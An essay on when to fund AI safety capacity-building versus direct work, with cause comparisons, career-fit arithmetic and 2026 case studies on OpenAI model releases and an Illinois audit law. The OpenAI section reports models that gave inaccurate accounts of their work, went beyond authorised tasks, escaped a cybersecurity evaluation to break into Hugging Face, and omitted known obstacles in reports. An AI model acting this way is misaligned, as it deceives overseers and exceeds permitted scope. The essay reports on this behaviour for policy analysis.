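Some people argue that people have the most leverage if AI arrives early, because the danger is greater and fewer people are prepared for it. Forethought also considered how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a handful of people then seize power. Taylor and MacAskill thought this was a particular danger if AI arrived very soon, because its abilities might jump too quickly for institutions to respond. They thought authoritarian governments would probably have more influence over AI if it arrived late.

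Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without takeover, on a scale from 0 to 1. Taylor's estimates were 0.21 for arrival in 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill's were 0.044 and 0.068. On these figures, someone should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29% more in it than in the 2035 one, using Taylor's estimates, or 54% more, using MacAskill's.

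Both ratios rest partly on what Taylor and MacAskill called "illegible guesses", and they said short timelines might have come out ahead if they had made the estimates on another day. They gave similar ratios even though they disagreed about the value of the future by a factor of four or five. The ratios are most useful as a reminder to multiply the reduction in risk by the value of what would be saved.

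The practical advice depends on the work people do. Taylor and MacAskill thought that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start direct work immediately should focus on short timelines, because they might well meet the 29% or 54% threshold. Funders probably should not, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, without time to train staff or start large projects. Forethought suggested that they plan for a date closer to 2035. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups that use AI, it tentatively suggested planning for about 2045.

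This advice can still reverse if the later scenario is more likely. If a researcher could reduce the risk twice as much in the 2027 scenario, that scenario would have 1.3 to 1.6 times the leverage of the 2035 one. But if she thought the 2035 scenario was twice as likely, she should plan for that one. The end of 2027 is less than fifteen months away, so people who want to help in that scenario have little time for anything except direct work.

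Under Forethought's division of labour, experienced people can do direct work while funders pay for the next group. The note also says that outreach to high-school and college students would be much less valuable if AI research were automated by 2027 than in the later scenarios.

### Will AI overtake new researchers?

Some people think newcomers won't have time to become useful. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that perhaps half of those who start working on AI safety in the next year will always be worse at research than the best AI systems. The commenter, who expected very powerful AI in 2028, would already put less effort into attracting complete beginners.

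Another commenter replied that most of the impact people have in AI safety comes from helping others understand AI and its dangers, and very little comes from research. They also thought that newcomers don't need five years of research experience, especially when AI tools can fill gaps in their knowledge. The first commenter agreed that the objection was much weaker for policy and communications. But they expected that anyone without a minimum background in AI safety would soon be unable to add much, because an AI agent could manage other AI agents just as well.

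Bergal has observed that many recruits start useful work within a year. If that holds, even a 2029 deadline would leave them about two years to do it. Someone else said that even high-school students sometimes start this quickly.

Two years may still be too little to justify recruiting instead of doing direct work. If each recruit contributes two years of work, a recruiter has to bring in at least one person for every two years of effort to break even, even if nobody leaves and every recruit is as good as the recruiter. An organiser who brings five capable people into the field each year would easily manage this. The recruiter in the earlier worked example, who had only a 20% chance of success each year, would fall well short.

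In experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI agents beat human proposals for fixing known faults in AI models, which gives the objection some support. But those agents had clear scores to work towards, which much AI safety work lacks. Recruits who can choose problems, check results or deal with governments seem more likely to stay useful than those who learn only to run standard experiments.

### Saving for AI labour

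The same progress could make money more useful later. If AI systems can eventually do good safety research, a funder may be able to pay to run thousands of them at once, without spending years finding and training people. Taylor and MacAskill gave this as another reason for funders to plan for medium timelines. They thought that if human-level AI arrived later, progress afterwards would probably be slower, leaving more time to use it for research before much more powerful systems appeared.

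Suppose a year of research by a person costs $200,000 today, and an AI system will later do the same amount of equally good research for $20,000. A million dollars then buys 5 years of research now or 50 later. Ignoring investment returns and diminishing returns, saving the money is better if there is more than a 10% chance that funders will be able to buy the AI research in time to use it.

However, other buyers would want the same systems, and their developers might keep the best ones for themselves. Progress might also be too fast to leave any useful period. Cook and Corlouer included a last-minute burst of spending in some versions of their model. They assumed that a funder who knew AGI was six months away could spend only 10% of its money in that time. They also expected low returns, as doubling research spending would speed up progress by only about 4%. This last period still raised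 the value of the best plan by 36%, but it also increased how much the funder should spend beforehand.

Somebody also has to decide what AI systems doing research should work on and notice when their results are wrong. A fund that saves all its money and trains nobody could have plenty of AI labour and no one to supervise it. The prospect of cheap AI labour is therefore a reason to save some money and train people who can direct research, but it weakens the case for training people to do routine research.

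### Donations from Anthropic staff

Expected donations from people connected with Anthropic could also change the best time to spend. If a lot of new money will arrive soon, the best projects of the next few years may get funding anyway, and existing donors can do more good by giving now.

In the square-root model, an existing donor with a budget of 1 should spend 52% now if nobody else is giving. If new donors are certain to spend 0.5 next year, the figure rises to 74%. If they will spend more than about 1.07, the existing donor should spend everything now. Trammell found a similar pattern, in which different donors pay for different periods.

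The main evidence for this money is that people expect it, and the commenter who predicted it on Bergal's post gave no amount or date. The value of shares in AI companies also depends on how AI develops. Forethought expects the AI safety community to be fairly rich if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, but unable to spend most of its money well by then. If progress takes longer, a crash or a new competitor could destroy much of that wealth. Donors with AI shares may therefore be richest if AI develops quickly, which would also leave them the least time to spend the money.

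They could reduce this mismatch by selling some of their shares early and paying for projects or staff now. Other donors can prepare by funding grantmakers and others who would turn a sudden increase in money into good work. Much of that preparation is Phase 1 work, even though the reason to do it now is that time may be short.

### What should change the mix

Many capacity-building projects take about five years to pay off, so a change in the chance of transformative AI within five years is more informative than a change in the median date. If Ord's estimate of that chance rose from one in five to one in two, a five-year project would have to be twice as good as immediate direct work, up from 1.25 times. Forecasters could help by updating their five-year estimates every few months without changing their definition of transformative AI.

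Funders should also track how fast their capacity is growing by counting the people who do useful work and the money donors have committed. If growth fell to 5% a year, resources would take 14 years to double, and acting now would be better under the simple model, even with Ord's median of 2038.

Researchers could test whether AI is overtaking newcomers by giving the same problems to recruits using AI tools and to the AI tools alone. If the recruits added nothing after a year of training, programmes should teach other skills or shrink. If outside organisations could buy AI research that experienced reviewers judged to be as good as human work, funders would have more reason to save money for it and to train reviewers.

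Some opportunities for direct work will pass before any of these measurements are complete. A government writing its first AI law this year may not reopen the subject for a decade, so people who already know what they want in the law should speak to the government now.

A year without transformative AI is only weak evidence against forecasts of early arrival. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that it would arrive by early 2029, and Ord gave about 10%. If 2029 begins without it, someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally should still give Kokotajlo's a weight of about 44%, down from 50%.

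## How the choice differs between AI safety and other causes

Some causes already have programmes that donors can fund, while others offer little to fund except preparation. Donors who judge causes by what their money can buy this year will therefore favour those that finished preparing earlier, whether or not those causes matter most.

### Comparing causes at different stages

Suppose AI safety is the most important problem, but nobody has yet proposed a direct project on it that deserves funding. A donor with $1 million can pay for an AI safety training programme or for bednets. At GiveWell's average of about $5,500 per life, the bednets save about 180 children. By the end of the year, the training programme has taught a few dozen people new skills but has not changed the risk from AI. The bednets win easily only because the donor is comparing preparation in one cause with a finished programme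 in another.

Supporters of AI safety can make the opposite mistake. If they multiply the importance of the problem by the number of trainees, they assume that every trainee already makes AI safer.

A like-for-like comparison needs an estimate of the direct work that the training will lead to, reduced to allow for delay and failure. To take invented numbers, suppose $1 million does 100 units of good in an existing health programme. In AI safety it would do 300, if there were good direct projects to spend it on. A $1 million training programme that succeeds leads, five years later, to as much extra direct work as $3 million would buy. The programme has a 40% chance of success, and there is an 80% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then, which is Ord's estimate. There is also a 50% chance that somebody has worked out good projects for the trainees to do. The expected value is:

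3 × 300 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 144

Training is the better choice here unless the chance of good projects falls below about 35%. Recruiters can easily overlook this chance because they meet their recruits but don't see which projects are missing. Planning that raised the chance from 50% to 60% would add about 29 units to this programme's value, and a similar amount to every other programme that trains people for the same work.

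The harm from delay differs between causes. A better malaria programme in five years will not help a child who dies of the disease next year. Delaying AI safety work may do very little harm until transformative AI is close, and then forfeit almost all of the work's value. A donor who applies the same yearly discount to both causes will therefore misjudge the effect of delay in at least one of them.

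Global health went through a preparatory phase too. GiveWell was doing research long before donors had given $2 billion on its advice. Comparing its first small research team with an established vaccination campaign would have led a donor to badly underrate the team. Research into new charities may still be the best use of the next $1 million in global health, so the donor should compare the best available use of the money in each cause, whether that is Phase 1 or Phase 2 work.

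### Alignment research in 2022

In *Longtermist EA needs more Phase 2 work*, Cotton-Barratt classified almost all alignment research as Phase 1. Aaron Scher replied that Phase 1 work was still the best option for AI in almost all cases.

Scher could imagine some Phase 2 work in AI safety, such as a United Nations division that monitors the computing power companies use for AI, but he considered ideas like that very intractable. He thought prizes for alignment research might also count as Phase 2, though he expected most of the winning work to end up on forums that only the community reads. He considered policy work Phase 1 until a policy had enough momentum for others to implement it well without effective altruists, and he thought longtermists were "embarrassingly far" from having robustly good policy ideas.

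Both men were describing a field whose work few outsiders used. AI companies had less reason to apply alignment research when their products mostly answered questions, and no American state had a law on catastrophic risk from AI. Two events in 2026 show how much has changed.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had failed to meet the company's safety and alignment standards. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some of them gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them first.

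The model had improved in other ways. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. The two results may be connected, since an agent that tries harder to finish a task has more chances to overstep its instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

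OpenAI had claimed success on this problem less than a month earlier. *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the previous model, described a test based on an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI attributed GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the choice of data to how it graded the model's behaviour.

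This work passes Cotton-Barratt's test. If every longtermist had disappeared on 29 September, the public would still have been spared a less trustworthy model, and OpenAI would still have had the tests that exposed the model's faults. Some people who do such work came from the community. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, received a copy of *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard and later ran the university's AI safety group, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. But by then a company had the results of OpenAI's testing.

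Alignment researchers' share of the credit is less clear. A business that pays for an AI agent wants it to follow instructions and report honestly, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold back a model that did neither. Researchers with no interest in existential risk might have built similar tests. Passing Cotton-Barratt's test shows that the benefit would outlast the community, but the community may not have been needed to produce it.

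The benefit was also fairly short-lived. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had by then cut off the models' internet access and resumed the training it had paused over security incidents. OpenAI judged the new models similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The release's safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on this "blocker deception". Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI told users it was still investigating the cause.

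GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short in two areas, one of which was honest reporting. OpenAI kept it from the public partly for that reason, but seven weeks later released another model with at least a milder fault of the same kind. The tests clearly influenced what OpenAI sold, but they did not lead to a lasting solution.

Omissions like these could matter for much larger risks. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quoted OpenAI's warning that a model might give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. If those experiments test the safety of the next model, an omission could lead people to trust a dangerous system. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so good results are weaker evidence of how it behaves at other times.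 thezvi thought that merely matching the previous model's scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because he expected tests to become more misleading as models improved.

### The Illinois audit law

On 6 July 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, which legislators modelled on laws in California and New York (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). All three states require developers of the most advanced AI models to have protocols for preventing a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a large-scale hack. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the laws as aimed at models that bring in more than $500 million a year, so they affect few companies.

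Illinois went further than the other two by requiring developers to have an independent audit of their safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The bill passed almost unanimously even though President Trump had warned states against regulating AI.

According to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, the auditors review whether developers comply with their own policies. Suppose one company promises to test each model for a week and does so, while another promises a month and stops after three weeks. Only the first complies, although the second tested its model three times as long. A company could also respond to the law by promising less testing.

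The same limit would apply to a decision like OpenAI's in September. An auditor could find out whether the company followed its written standard before releasing a model. If the standard allowed a model that omits obstacles more often than the last one, the auditor would have no breach to report. The law is most useful against companies that announce strict policies and then ignore them when a competitor gets ahead.

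A statute passes Cotton-Barratt's test more clearly than almost anything else longtermists might work on, because Illinois would keep enforcing it even if nobody had heard of longtermism. Scher's condition, that others must be able to implement the policy well, is harder to meet. Auditing an AI developer requires people who know how to test advanced models, and many of them have come through programmes that longtermist donors fund. Without these people, companies might still get their yearly audits, but from firms that could check the paperwork and not the tests. The law may therefore need Phase 1 work, in this case training auditors, to deliver its full Phase 2 benefit.

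Congress could also limit what states do next. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, incident reporting and third-party auditing. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported in late November that the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in force. Democrats take control of the House in January. Pritzker has asked them to require risk assessment, testing and monitoring nationwide without overriding what states have already done, but CBS News considered it uncertain whether Trump would sign such a law.

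Longtermists can't claim all the credit for this. Legislators, consumer groups and voters had their own reasons to want rules for AI, and working out what any one group contributed would take detailed evidence about who drafted and promoted the bill. Still, three states have now done something that Scher would have thought in 2022 required policy ideas nobody had.

### How far the 2022 claim still holds

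"Almost all" is too strong for alignment research in late 2026. Companies use this research to train the models they sell, and test results can stop a release. Government bodies use it too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

Apollo also shows how preparation can turn into direct work. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, began doing safety research on the side in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, then went through MATS and started Apollo. Within four years of that grant, Apollo was testing a leading company's new model. A funder applying the formula above in 2022 would have had to guess at this kind of path. Apollo is a single success, though, and the calculation should also include the funder's other grants from that year.

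The claim is still right about much of the research on AI systems far more capable than today's. Few people besides other alignment researchers could now use a theoretical paper on how to supervise an AI that outthinks every human. Nobody has counted how much AI safety work the claim fits.

Direct work in AI safety can grow without giving donors more to fund. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and does not need a donor's $1 million to test its own models. Donors can do more by funding people the companies don't control, such as outside evaluators and advocates for better laws. For donors who also prefer not to rely on the companies' word, these are the projects to compare with bednets.

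Scher's reply is now somewhat weaker, because it depended on there being no promising direct project on AI. Someone who agrees with him can still argue that the direct work now available fixes faults in present models and that only more researchers will solve the harder problem. But they now have to show that building capacity is better than doing that direct work.

### Health, animals and pandemics

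The case for direct funding is simplest in global health. Charities know how to distribute bednets and vitamin supplements, researchers have tested both, and more money usually means that more children receive them. The Against Malaria Foundation, for example, has already provided more than 500 million nets. People can still build capacity in this cause by looking for better programmes or persuading new donors, but to be worthwhile, that work has to do more good than giving the same money to charities that save lives now.

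Campaigns for farmed animals are at a slightly earlier stage. The Open Wing Alliance counts over 2,500 cage-free commitments, but hens benefit only when companies change their suppliers. Anyone can read a company's pledge, note the deadline and later ask what eggs it buys. If 1,000 companies made a pledge and 70% kept it, counting pledges would overstate the campaign's results by more than 40%.

Some companies might also stop keeping their pledges if no campaigners were left to check. Like the Illinois law, these pledges depend partly on outsiders and work better if someone competent is monitoring them. Money spent monitoring old pledges may help more hens than money spent winning new ones.

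Biosecurity is closer to AI safety. In January 2022, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Ethan Alley published the list of biosecurity projects that Cotton-Barratt welcomed that year. It included a system for detecting new pathogens early and much better protective equipment, and people have since worked on both. The research organisation SecureBio runs the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which sequences genetic material from wastewater to look for unfamiliar pathogens. Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit founded in 2023, works on protective equipment and other defences.

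A detection system and a better mask are both harder to expand than a bednet programme. The detection system is useful only if somebody acts on its warnings, and the mask helps only once a factory has made it and a hospital or household has it on hand. But once a hospital has a stock of masks, they will work even if the effective altruism movement no longer exists. A donor can also see what each further step would cost, which is a great advantage over most work on AI alignment.

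AI safety and biosecurity increasingly overlap. According to Infobae, both GPT-6.2 models reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, and the Illinois law includes biological weapon attacks among the catastrophes that developers must plan for. Better masks would help against an engineered disease even if an AI system had helped design it. Someone who ranks AI first because of its dangers could therefore reasonably fund biosecurity, which offers more practical ways to reduce some of the same danger.

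### General or cause-specific capacity

People who decide to build capacity still have to choose what kind. General capacity consists of people and money that could go to any cause, such as the members of a university effective altruism group. Cause-specific capacity is meant for one problem, such as the people trained by an AI safety fellowship. General recruits can move to another cause if priorities change, while people who join through a cause-specific programme are useful sooner.

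How likely priorities are to change matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $1 million spent on a general programme eventually puts four people to work on whichever cause is then most important. Spent on an AI programme, the money puts six people to work on AI. If another cause turns out to matter more, only two of the six are willing to switch. With a probability q that this happens, the AI programme supplies an average of:

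6 × (1 − q) + 2 × q = 6 − 4q

The AI programme does better if q is below 50%. If all six would refuse to move, as Max Daniel worried some AI safety researchers would, the threshold falls to a third. The calculation leaves out timing, which favours the AI programme further if its recruits start work a year or two earlier.

In a 2023 post drawing on her work at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel argued that effective altruists who prioritize existential risk should talk more about that risk and about transformative technology in their outreach, and less about effective altruism and longtermism. Many used "effective altruist" as a label for people who shared their goals, and she feared that this put off people who would have been valuable. Someone who thinks AI could kill them doesn't need a philosophical argument about future generations to start working on preventing that. The strongest objection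 she could think of was that she knew of relatively few people working full-time on these risks who had been drawn in by the existential risk message alone.

80,000 Hours moved in the same direction in 2025, when it decided to focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030 and that too few people were working on the risks. It kept its existing advice on other causes online, but put most of its new effort into AI. EA Funds has gone further by closing its Long-Term Future Fund and launching a Transformative AI Fund, which will have full-time staff and mainly support technical safety and governance.

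Supporters of a cause-neutral movement think it should promote a way of choosing causes without favouring any particular cause. In 2024 Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, committed the organisation to what he called a "principles-first" approach. The principles include impartiality, taking the scale of a problem seriously, recognising trade-offs and being willing to find out that one is wrong. On this view, people who have learned to compare causes can respond when the next important problem appears, as some did when they moved from global poverty to AI.

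The careers Bergal collected include both routes. Aric Floyd was in his late teens when he searched online for the most effective charities and found GiveWell. He encountered the wider movement in 2020, attended a workshop on AI risk in 2022 and now presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours. A programme that recruited only people worried about AI would probably have missed him at the start. Adam Kaufman came to Redwood through a reading group on AI safety at Harvard and did not need to learn about any other cause first.

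In the 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, 14 of the 329 respondents named the writing of Peter Singer, a philosopher best known for his arguments about global poverty and animals, among their four main influences. Only five named an online course in AI safety. General ideas clearly led some people to work on existential risk. But there were fewer ways to enter AI safety directly when the respondents chose their careers, so the answers don't show which kind of recruitment would work better now.

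For most people whose main aim is to reduce the risk from AI soon, the case for AI-specific programmes is stronger. News about AI now persuades many people who would once have needed philosophical arguments, and new recruits have limited time to become useful. But as more funders and career advisers concentrate on AI, an additional general programme may become more valuable, because fewer people are left to do its work. Somebody has to notice if AI safety stops being the best use of an extra $1 million, and people whose jobs depend on AI safety are poorly placed to do so.

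### Personal fit

Cotton-Barratt pointed out that people unsuited to alignment research can do other useful work, even if AI matters more than anything else for the future. Commenters on *Longtermist EA needs more Phase 2 work* suggested software as one option. One, who was hiring at the time, counted Manifold Markets, a website where people bet on future events, as Phase 2 work. Another said the same of Elicit, an AI research tool. Both seem to have been describing their own projects and had a reason to describe them favorably, but outsiders can use either product. A good software engineer who finds alignment theory baffling may well do more good working on products like these.

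Differences in personal fit can easily be larger than differences between causes. If an hour of good work on AI is worth three times as much as an hour of good work on animal welfare, someone who is five times better at running animal campaigns than at AI work would still do more good running the campaigns. Rankings of causes describe the value of a typical person's work, so they don't account for an individual's strengths.

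AI safety also has jobs for people who don't want to do research. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety, decided that research did not interest her and worked in web development for a while. She had already helped run a conference that had to change venue at the last minute, and she later founded The Curve, a conference on AI. Floyd had acted in film and television before he began presenting videos. Neither would have used their best skills much in alignment research.

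Moving is harder to justify for someone who already does valuable work elsewhere, which is why one of Bergal's readers objected to pressing experienced people to switch to AI safety. Suppose a public health manager does 10 units of good a year. She could spend two years retraining, during which she does none, and then look for a job in AI safety in which she would do 20 units a year. If she doesn't find one, she returns to her old work. Over ten years she would do 100 units if she stayed. If she tries to move and has a 50% chance of finding such a job, she can expect:

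0.5 × 8 × 20 + 0.5 × 8 × 10 = 120

If her chance is 25%, the two choices are equally good, and if it is lower, she should stay. Her chance may not be high, since MATS rejects most applicants and a place there doesn't guarantee a job. The calculation also assumes that her old employer would take her back and that nobody suffers lasting harm while she is away.

The choice also depends on who would replace her. If the clinic can hire someone who does the job 90% as well, it loses only one unit a year when she leaves, and moving looks much better. If she is the only person who knows how to run the programme, the clinic could lose far more than 10. A recruiter who has just met her is unlikely to know which is true, so her own judgement and her colleagues' deserve more weight than a general ranking of causes.

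She may not have to risk two years to find out. When Neel Nanda was a student unsure about AI safety, an adviser at 80,000 Hours told him that he was being too perfectionist and should gather information before deciding about the rest of his life. A manager with a family and a mortgage can't do that as easily as a student, but she could take a short course or spend a few evenings helping an AI policy group. She might also look for work that uses what she already knows. A biosecurity organisation needs people who understand how hospitals buy and store equipment, and states that require AI audits will need people who have inspected institutions and can tell when one is hiding something.
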